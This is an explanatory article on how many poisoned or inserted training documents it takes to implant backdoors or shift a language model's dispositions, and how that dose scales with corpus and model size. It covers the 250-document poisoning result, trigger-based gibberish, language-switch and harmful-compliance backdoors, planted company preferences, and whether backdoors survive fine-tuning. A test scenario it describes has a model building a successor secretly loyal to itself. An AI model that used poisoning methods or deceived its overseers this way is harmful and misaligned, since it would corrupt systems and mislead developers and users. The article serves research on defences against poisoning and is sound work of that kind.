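# How much training data it takes to change a language model's dispositions, and how that amount changes with model size

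## What is being measured: documents, tokens, shares and dispositions

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, called the training corpus. Along with grammar and facts, it picks up habits of conduct, such as how readily it flatters users, whether it admits errors, and what it does when a task offers a chance to deceive. A disposition is a tendency of this kind that appears across many situations without a special cue. Developers want to set dispositions deliberately, and outsiders may want to tamper with them. Both need to know how much text this takes, and whether the amount grows as models and their corpora grow.

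Two lines of research address this question, but they report their results in different units. Security researchers study data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the training corpus to implant an unwanted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 such documents were enough to implant the behaviour in every model they trained, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have instead added documents about well-behaved AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made such documents about one percent of their corpus. Comparing a count with a percentage requires knowing how developers train these models.

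### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, in many small steps that each make the actual continuation of some passage a little more probable. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, usually in billions. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, so developers give both the total number of parameters and the number active at any one time. For instance, DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

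A token is a piece of text, either a word or a fragment of one. By a common rule of thumb, one token is about three quarters of an English word. A document is a single item in the corpus, such as a web page, a code file or a scientific paper. Documents vary greatly in length, so the number of documents alone doesn't determine the number of tokens. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens, while the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues generated with language models average roughly 740 (about 11 billion tokens in 14.9 million documents).

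Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages with an openness few developers have matched, for two models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining came first and was by far the longest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls and academic papers. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, including some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for later stages. The developers then trained the models on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, the developers turned it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers, then training it on pairs of better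 and worse answers, and finally applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that meet some criterion.

The names of the training stages are not standardized. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, divides pretraining into a general stage of over 30 trillion tokens, a stage of about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens and a long-context stage of some hundreds of billions. The middle stage serves much the same purpose as midtraining in Olmo 3 but uses fifty times as many tokens. *No Second Run* (2026) sets out a recipe with five stages before post-training, ranging from about 100 billion to 7 trillion tokens. Readers therefore can't infer much about the dose from knowing that a researcher added documents "in midtraining" unless they also know how many tokens that stage used.

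### Why larger models usually train on more data

Until 2022 developers mostly enlarged their models and left the amount of data alone. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this wasted computing power. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the loss L, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

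L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, A/N^p is the penalty for having too small a model, and B/D^q is the penalty for having too little data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so under a fixed compute budget, reducing one penalty increases the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives pA/N^p = qB/D^q at the optimum. The fitted exponents p and q are nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal, the optimal ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/p) for any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and notes that with exponents of about 0.35, the ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A.

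"Chinchilla-optimal" now means training on twenty tokens per parameter. The term comes from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their prediction, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used as much computation as Gopher, a model four times its size, and outperformed it on most tasks. Under this rule, a model ten times as large needs a corpus ten times as large. Researchers therefore long expected poisoning to become harder with scale, because if an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, the number of documents to plant grows with the model.

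Many current models are trained well past the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. That ratio minimises only the computation used in training, but a widely used model also needs computation every time it answers, and a smaller model needs less. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes both. In its example, a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use, saves 17 percent of the total computation by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. The paper's own training runs reached 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, whose loss was still falling slowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated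 that the ratio of data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models whose parameters anyone can download (summary listed under *Open-weight models*).

The number of training tokens per parameter now varies very widely between models, as the table shows. The figure for Llama 3 comes from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. The ratios for GPT-3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 are calculated from the published sizes.

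| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (per active parameter) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
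| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 153 (1,640) | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 113 (2,460) | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 (670) | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Models in the same family can be trained on the same amount of data regardless of their size. The largest Qwen3 model has almost 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but both were trained on the same 36 trillion tokens.

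### Backdoors and dispositions

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, the trigger is a short string of characters. The poisoned model answers with gibberish when a prompt contains this string and writes normally otherwise. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it.

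Tice and colleagues measure a disposition with 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to its developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while arranging for it to look compliant. The same leaning should show without any code word and in quite different situations, such as when the model could avoid being shut down or hide what it can do. A model's misalignment rate is the share of cases in which it picks the misaligned action.

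Backdoors and changes of disposition differ in degree, and in practice the difference is how narrow the condition for the behaviour is. Tice and colleagues define what they measure as the range of behaviours a base model draws from when it plays a particular persona, and a prompt that casts the model as an AI assistant is itself a kind of cue, though a very broad one. A backdoor can also trigger something broad, such as a general readiness to comply with harmful requests. How narrow the condition is affects how one measures the behaviour. For a backdoor, it is enough to compare the same model with and without the trigger. Detecting a change of disposition requires comparing two models, one trained with the added documents and one without, across many situations, preferably including some that the documents never described.

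### The dose and how it might grow

The dose is the amount of inserted data, which can be stated as a number of documents, a number of tokens or a share of the training corpus. Souly and colleagues inserted 250 poisoned documents, totaling 420,000 tokens. These made up 0.0035 percent of the corpus for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which had 13 billion. The share fell through dilution, because the amount of ordinary data grew while the amount of inserted data stayed the same.

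A share also depends on the total used to calculate it. A billion tokens inserted during the midtraining of Olmo 3 would be one percent of that stage but less than 0.02 percent of everything the base model trained on. Repetition complicates document counts, because developers often train on some of their data more than once. A document used three times can be counted once, as a unique document, or three times, once for each use in training. The corpus in *No Second Run* holds 10.5 trillion unique tokens, for about 11.8 trillion tokens of training.

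Whether a dose is "enough" depends on the target. A dose-response curve plots the strength of the resulting behaviour, such as the percentage of triggered prompts that set off a backdoor or the misalignment rate, against the amount of data inserted. Some curves stay flat and then climb steeply, so it makes sense to speak of a threshold. Others rise or fall gradually, and the "dose needed" is then the dose that produces whatever level the experimenter regards as sufficient. Comparing curves from corpora of different sizes can show whether the effect depends on the number of inserted documents or their share of the corpus, because the curves coincide when plotted against the measure that matters.

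A single formula covers both possibilities and those in between:

dose needed = c × D^β

D is again the size of the corpus in tokens, and c is a constant that absorbs everything else, including the quality of the documents and the chosen target. The exponent β is unrelated to the exponents in the loss formula above. With β = 0 the dose is the same number of documents for every corpus, the hypothesis of a constant count. With β = 1 it grows in proportion to the corpus, the hypothesis of a constant share. None of the experiments uses this notation, which serves here only as a way to compare them. Suppose that 1,000 documents suffice in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The formula then gives:

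| Corpus | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 1,000 documents | 1,000 documents | 1,000 documents |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 | about 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

β could be below zero or above one. Estimating it requires measuring the dose needed at two or more corpus sizes, because an experiment at one size gives only the dose at that size. With two sizes, β is the logarithm of the ratio of the doses divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the corpus sizes.

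The estimate can mislead even with several corpora, because model size tends to change along with corpus size. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models generally learn more from each example, so the dose needed might rise with corpus size through dilution and fall with the number of parameters. In a series of Chinchilla-optimal models, corpus and parameters grow together, and a flat dose could mean that neither matters or that their effects cancel. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained their models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. A family such as Qwen3 would allow the reverse test, because its corpus is fixed while the number of parameters varies. Every value of β then predicts the same dose for all sizes, so any difference between the models would have to come from the number of parameters.

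The timing of the inserted data is a separate variable. Documents near the start of pretraining are followed by trillions of other tokens, which may weaken their effect, while documents in midtraining are followed only by post-training. In some experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model from its halfway point, and Tice and colleagues included versions with the synthetic documents only in the last tenth of base training. Neither set of runs is directly comparable with one that spreads the same documents evenly throughout training.

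The value of β may depend on the kind of behaviour, and for dispositions it makes a large practical difference. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents alongside 550 billion tokens of other text. For a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, keeping the count constant would mean using 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, about 0.017 percent of the total, while keeping the share constant would mean using 330 billion.

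## The 250-document experiment

The main evidence that a constant number of documents is enough comes from backdoor experiments. When Souly and colleagues released their results in October 2025, security researchers usually stated the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training corpus. The closest earlier experiment had trained all its models on the same amount of text, so it couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

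### The attacker's budget as a percentage

In that earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, following the recipe of an earlier generation of Olmo. They assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the training tokens and tested four attacks. Three take effect only when a trigger appears: in "denial-of-service" the model answers with gibberish, in "context extraction" it repeats its prompt, which may hold confidential text, and in "jailbreaking" it complies with harmful requests. The fourth, "belief manipulation", has no trigger and biases the model in particular comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable or whether California is larger than Texas.

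After pretraining, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Every attack except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect. They then reduced the amount of poisoned data for the denial-of-service attack by a factor of ten at a time. The attack had a clear effect at 0.001 percent of the corpus and above, and at 0.01 percent it was about as strong as at 0.1 percent, for every model size.

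All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.001 percent was always one million tokens. The design therefore isolates the effect of parameter count. Larger models leaked more of their prompts under context extraction attacks. For the other attacks, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size, but they tested doses ten times apart, which would hide a moderate effect.

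Belief manipulation comes closer to a disposition than the other attacks, since it affects every user who asks about the topic. The models favoured the planted answer even on questions that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of the poisoned documents. But the change was narrow, because those questions covered the same hundred comparisons as the documents. They also tested only one amount of poisoned data, 100 million tokens, so their result does not show how the amount required for a change that needs no trigger would grow with the corpus.

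Researchers still usually measured poisoned data as a percentage of the corpus. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated two of these attacks at 0.1 and 0.01 percent. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, described the earlier assumption that attackers must poison a certain percentage of the data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one of the largest current corpora, with 33 trillion training tokens. Poisoning 0.1 percent of it would take 33 billion tokens, or about 20 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

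### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which grows with model size, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and double that amount of text with each number of poisoned documents, which brought the total to 24 combinations. Because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, they ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

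The implanted behaviour was denial of service. Anthropic says it chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure and can be measured on a base model, without any post-training. Many behaviours that do more harm can't be tested on a base model. A base model will often continue a harmful request with harmful text, so a backdoor for harmful compliance only becomes visible after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Testing such a backdoor would have meant completing both pretraining and post-training for each model before learning anything about how many poisoned documents were needed.

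To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent text has a low perplexity because much of it is predictable, and randomly chosen tokens have a very high one. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100, which means that the tokens had, in a geometric average, a probability below 1 percent. Souly and colleagues instead looked at the difference made by the trigger. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 already means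 clearly degraded text, according to Anthropic.

The attack did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every size with 250. At the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger increased perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by more than 400 in the other three. With 500 documents, perplexity after the trigger followed nearly the same course at all four sizes, starting to climb a fifth to a quarter of the way through training and ending roughly 355 to 460 above normal. Without the trigger, the perplexity of the models' text stayed low throughout.

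### The arithmetic of the dose

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion.

If the attack had required a constant share of the training data, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed 0.0035 percent of its corpus. That is 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents. The attack succeeded with 250, less than a twentieth of that number. The table shows the same calculation for all four model sizes, along with the average amount of ordinary text between poisoned documents.

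| Model | Corpus | Share taken by 250 documents | Ordinary text per poisoned document | Documents needed under a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion | about 5,400 |

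The experiment doesn't rule out a dose that grows slowly with corpus size. Researchers tried only three doses, so the number of documents needed at each model size lies between 100 and 250. At most, the required dose grows from just over 100 documents for the smallest model to 250 for the largest, while the corpus grows almost 22-fold. In the formula dose = c × D^β, this gives β = log(2.5)/log(21.7), or about 0.3. A constant share, with β = 1, is far above that limit. It would require about 2,200 documents for the largest model even if 100 had been enough for the smallest.

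The course of training suggests that β is near zero or slightly below it. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity after the trigger begins to climb once the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models have trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model needed between 150 and 250. If larger models do need slightly fewer poisoned documents, that would fit with their learning more from each example. It would also fit the results of Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, who fine-tuned 24 existing models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones more susceptible.

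The runs with half and double the data are evidence that the effects of dilution and model size did not cancel each other out. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the attack succeeded after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. The same was true of the 2-billion-parameter model at 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens. If the attack required a constant share of the training data, that number would have quadrupled between the smallest and largest corpus for each model.

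It is still unclear whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed number of tokens, because the average document length was the same in all the main runs. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a similar number of tokens is needed. Their denial-of-service attack had a clear effect at one million tokens but not at 100,000, while Souly and colleagues' attack began to work between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents).

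### Documents, batches and updates

A second set of pretraining runs tested a different behaviour and varied how the model received the poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, which has released copies of the model saved at many points in its training. The poisoned model switches from English to German after the trigger. This change is more structured than gibberish because the model must still produce language, and a researcher can check it without judging the quality of the text. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that cause the switch.

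Training adjusts all of a model's parameters once after each batch of text, in what is called a gradient step. Each Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the full training run had 143,000 batches. Souly and colleagues varied both the proportion of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch and how often poisoned batches occurred. At a given proportion, reaching the same success rate took the same number of poisoned samples regardless of how often poisoned batches occurred, but higher proportions required more samples.

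The researchers hypothesize that the number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data matters in addition to the number of samples. Fifty samples in one batch contribute to one parameter update, while the same samples spread over fifty batches contribute to fifty successive updates. In the 72 models trained from scratch, 250 documents were scattered at random over billions of tokens, so almost every document would have fallen in a different batch. The number of documents and the number of poisoned steps were therefore nearly equal, and those runs can't show whether poisoning takes a constant number of documents or a constant number of steps across model sizes.

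Souly and colleagues took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training and continued with batches that consisted entirely of poisoned samples. All three versions reached a high success rate after four such batches, so the amount of ordinary data already seen made no difference, even though it varied fourfold. But four full batches contain about 4,100 samples, many times the 250 documents that were enough in the main experiment. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the behaviours, models and learning rates differ, though the gap is in the direction that the hypothesis predicts. The number of poisoned samples needed seems to stay constant across corpus and model sizes but to depend on other training conditions.

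### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining and so makes it easier to vary the amount of ordinary data widely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned samples at random into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The absolute number of poisoned samples again largely determined the success rate, even as the ordinary data increased a hundredfold. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

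The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its fine-tuning service, for both harmful compliance and the switch to German. The success rate for the German switch passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 percent of the largest. The batch size was one, so each poisoned sample produced its own gradient step.

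To describe these results, Souly and colleagues searched by computer for the simplest equation that fitted them. For the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo they obtained

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the total number of samples and k the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned samples the exponent is 1, and the success rate is 2/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned sample multiplies the exponent by 0.9. The exponent therefore shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 1. Solving for the number of poisoned samples that gives a success rate s yields

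k = log[log(n/2) / log(1/s)] / log(1/0.9)

Dataset size enters the equation only as the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80 percent, going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises k by about 17 percent, equivalent to a β of about 0.03 over that range. The equation for Llama has a similar form, and the one for Pythia doesn't include the amount of ordinary data. Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit about as well and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the search allows. The equations are therefore better evidence that k depends weakly on dataset size within the tested range than that the same relationship holds beyond it.

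The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than the amount of ordinary data. When the researchers lowered it by a factor of 16 in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more samples at lower learning rates. The number needed was stable when the poisoned samples were mixed at random with the rest, but changed when they were concentrated in one part of the fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for some of what they observed.

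Because of these dependencies, the 250-document figure may not apply to another developer's model. With a different learning rate, the threshold might be several times higher or lower, even if it doesn't grow with the corpus.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The main pretraining runs included poisoned documents until the end, so they show little about what happens once the poisoning stops. Souly and colleagues tested this by training a nearly finished Pythia model on five poisoned batches, then on ordinary text for the rest of its schedule. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of ordinary text, so most of the drop came early. The poisoned model's scores on eight standard tests of ability stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

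This decay was measured over only about 995 ordinary batches after the poison, or 2.1 billion tokens. In a modern pretraining run, trillions of tokens follow the documents near the start. The learning rate was also near its lowest value then, so the model was changing slowly and had less opportunity to forget. Extending the logarithmic curve to trillions of tokens would be speculative.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples brought the success rate of the Llama backdoor close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Training aimed at the implanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers treated the switch to German as a stand-in for harmful conduct and fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, much as safety training pairs harmful requests with harmless answers. In two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one poisoned with 90 samples and the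 other with 180, between 50 and 100 corrective samples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30 percent, though not to zero. In Pythia, up to 2,000 corrective samples removed the backdoor almost completely, with or without general instruction training beforehand.

In GPT-3.5-turbo, reversing most of the change took about as many samples as implanting it. Removing a backdoor may be harder in practice, however, because the corrective data in this experiment concerned exactly the behaviour that the researchers had implanted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose corrective examples so precisely, and general safety training might miss it. Souly and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's service may adjust only a small number of parameters during fine-tuning, which could make a backdoor implanted that way easier to remove.

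Earlier experiments disagree about whether backdoors survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service backdoor, implanted with one million poisoned tokens, survived two kinds of post-training. Their jailbreak backdoor did not make the models measurably less safe after post-training, even with 100 million poisoned tokens, although the trigger often made the models produce degenerate text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn the more complicated pattern. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models, but they implanted the backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining. None of the 72 models in the main experiment went through post-training, and Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

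### How far the result carries

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to insert text while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, two co-authors at the Turing Institute, called the results "surprising and concerning" in remarks that The Independent reported, and put the number needed at "around 250". That was the lowest tested dose that worked in the main experiment, for one behaviour and one way of training. The numbers were lower in the fine-tuning experiments and much higher in the Pythia runs with fully poisoned batches.

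Press reports drew wider conclusions, such as Nolan's (2025) claim in Fortune that a very small number of malicious files can teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways" when triggered. In pretraining, the researchers implanted only gibberish and a change of language. They implanted harmful compliance only by fine-tuning pretrained models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to implant. Souly and colleagues likewise leave to future research whether more complex behaviours require more data.

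No model in the pretraining experiments had more than 13 billion parameters or was trained on more than about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is 127 times as large as the one used for the 13-billion-parameter model. For a corpus of that size, the dose would still be 250 documents if β = 0, and a little over 1,000 if β = 0.3, the steepest growth that the main runs allow. If the dose had to be a constant share of the corpus, it would be about 32,000. The uncertainty about β within the tested range therefore matters less than the possibility that the pattern changes at larger scales, which Anthropic leaves open.

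The experiment also did not test high ratios of training data to parameters. Including the runs with half and double the data, it covered 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, far below the ratios of many current models. Qwen3-0.6B is about as large as the smallest model in the experiment, but it trained on 1,500 times as many tokens as that model received even in its double-data runs. The document count may well stay constant over such long training, but a fourfold range at a fixed model size is weak evidence that it does.

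Souly and colleagues also expect the practical danger to depend on more than the number of poisoned documents. In Anthropic's view, attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any chosen text into a developer's corpus, so needing fewer documents helps them less than it might seem. They must also design a backdoor that survives post-training and any defences the developer adds. Developers can filter the data before training and examine the finished model for hidden behaviour, and they have the advantage of acting after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues argue that publishing the result favours defenders for this reason, and because defences designed to catch a fixed percentage of bad data could miss a few hundred documents.

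The most important limitation for dispositions is the narrow trigger. Both backdoors implanted in pretraining depended on an exact string. Souly and colleagues mention that a trigger could instead be a general feature of the prompt, such as a writing style shared by a group of users, but they did not test one. Experiments with progressively broader triggers, ending with no trigger, would show whether the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes as the backdoor becomes a disposition.

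## Other poisoning experiments across model sizes

In 2026 three research groups trained series of models from scratch on poisoned text to test for effects other than the gibberish and language switch that Souly and colleagues studied: a preference that needs no trigger, a harmful action by an AI agent, and generally worse predictions. Older fine-tuning experiments cover much larger models. Only the preference experiment varied the corpus in a way that allows an estimate of β for an implanted behaviour.

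### A preference between two companies

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praise the favoured company for qualities such as safety, comfort or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. Each test question has two answers that are identical except that the company names are swapped. A model's score is the percentage of test questions for which it gives the higher probability to the answer that praises the favoured company, so a model with no preference would score about 50%.

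The researchers trained models of five sizes on web text from the corpus behind Olmo 3. Each model received about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and the poison made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of those tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on the same clean set of chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points the poison raised the score compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

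| Model | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

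At a share of 0.1 percent, the shift in the base model hardly varies with size. Graf and colleagues describe the effect on base models as roughly stable across sizes, particularly at the higher shares, as we would expect if the amount of poisoned data needed were a constant share of the training data. But at 0.001 percent the shift nearly quadruples between the smallest model and the largest, and at 0.01 percent it doubles. The stability at 0.1 percent probably reflects a ceiling, since no model moved by more than 21 points at any share. All five sizes may already have reached the largest shift that these questions and answers can produce.

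### Equal shares and equal amounts

Graf and colleagues do not compare their models at equal amounts of poison, but their results include four pairs of runs in which the amounts nearly match. The token counts below are calculated by multiplying the sizes and shares they give. In one pair, both models trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent, or 2.6 million, were poison. The 709-million-parameter model trained on 28.4 billion tokens and received about the same amount of poison, 2.8 million tokens, at a share of only 0.01 percent.

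| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Base shift | After fine-tuning | Larger model | Base shift | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 and 0.28 million | 65 million | +9.5 | +5.5 | 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 0.60 and 0.52 million | 150 million | +16.0 | +5.3 | 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 and 2.8 million | 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 709 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 6.0 and 5.2 million | 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 1.3 billion | +18.7 | +3.3 |

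In three of the four pairs of base models, equal amounts of poison produced shifts that differed by less than two points, although the larger model trained on about nine to eleven times as much text. In the fourth pair, the larger model shifted clearly less, by 11.2 points compared with 16.0 for the smaller model. The two pairs with millions of poisoned tokens are weaker evidence because both models in each pair are close to the measure's maximum.

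The same figures give a rough value for β. Suppose the target is a shift of 11 points in the base model, about halfway to the ceiling. Interpolating between the tested doses on a logarithmic scale, and extrapolating very slightly for the two largest models, gives a required dose of about 380,000 tokens at 65 million parameters, 220,000 at 150 million, 350,000 at 260 million, 270,000 at 709 million and 490,000 at 1.3 billion. The largest model's corpus is twenty times the size of the smallest model's, but its required dose is 1.3 times as large, which corresponds to a β of about 0.1. If the required dose were a constant share of the corpus, the largest model would have needed 7.6 million tokens.

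For base models, then, a preference without a trigger seems to follow the amount of poison much more closely than its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues report no runs that vary the amount of data at a fixed model size, so the effects of dilution and model size could still be cancelling out. That wouldn't change the predicted dose for a larger model trained at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but it would matter for a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

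All the poison for a given pair of companies came from the same 40 questions and answers, so larger doses repeated the same texts more often. At roughly 50 tokens each, every one appeared about 13 times in the smallest dose and about 26,000 times in the largest, a 2,000-fold range in total tokens. A more varied set might have raised the ceiling, but the experiment does not show whether variety can substitute for repetition.

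### What remains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference, and removed more of it in the larger models. At the 0.1 percent share, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its shift, the 150- and 260-million-parameter models kept 28 and 25 percent, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The decline with model size was less regular at lower shares. At 0.001 percent, the three smaller models kept 60 percent or more of a small shift, and the two larger ones kept 14 and 21 percent. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of a point or two between individual runs may be noise, but the larger models retained less at every share.

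The near-constant dose in the base models therefore does not carry over to the fine-tuned ones. In all four matched pairs, the larger model ended up with the smaller shift. The 1.3-billion-parameter model retained shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points as the poison rose from half a million tokens to 52 million, and no tested dose left it with the 5.5 points that the smallest model retained after 260,000 tokens. These runs cannot be used to estimate β for a preference that survives fine-tuning, because the dose the larger models would need, if one exists, lies outside the tested range.

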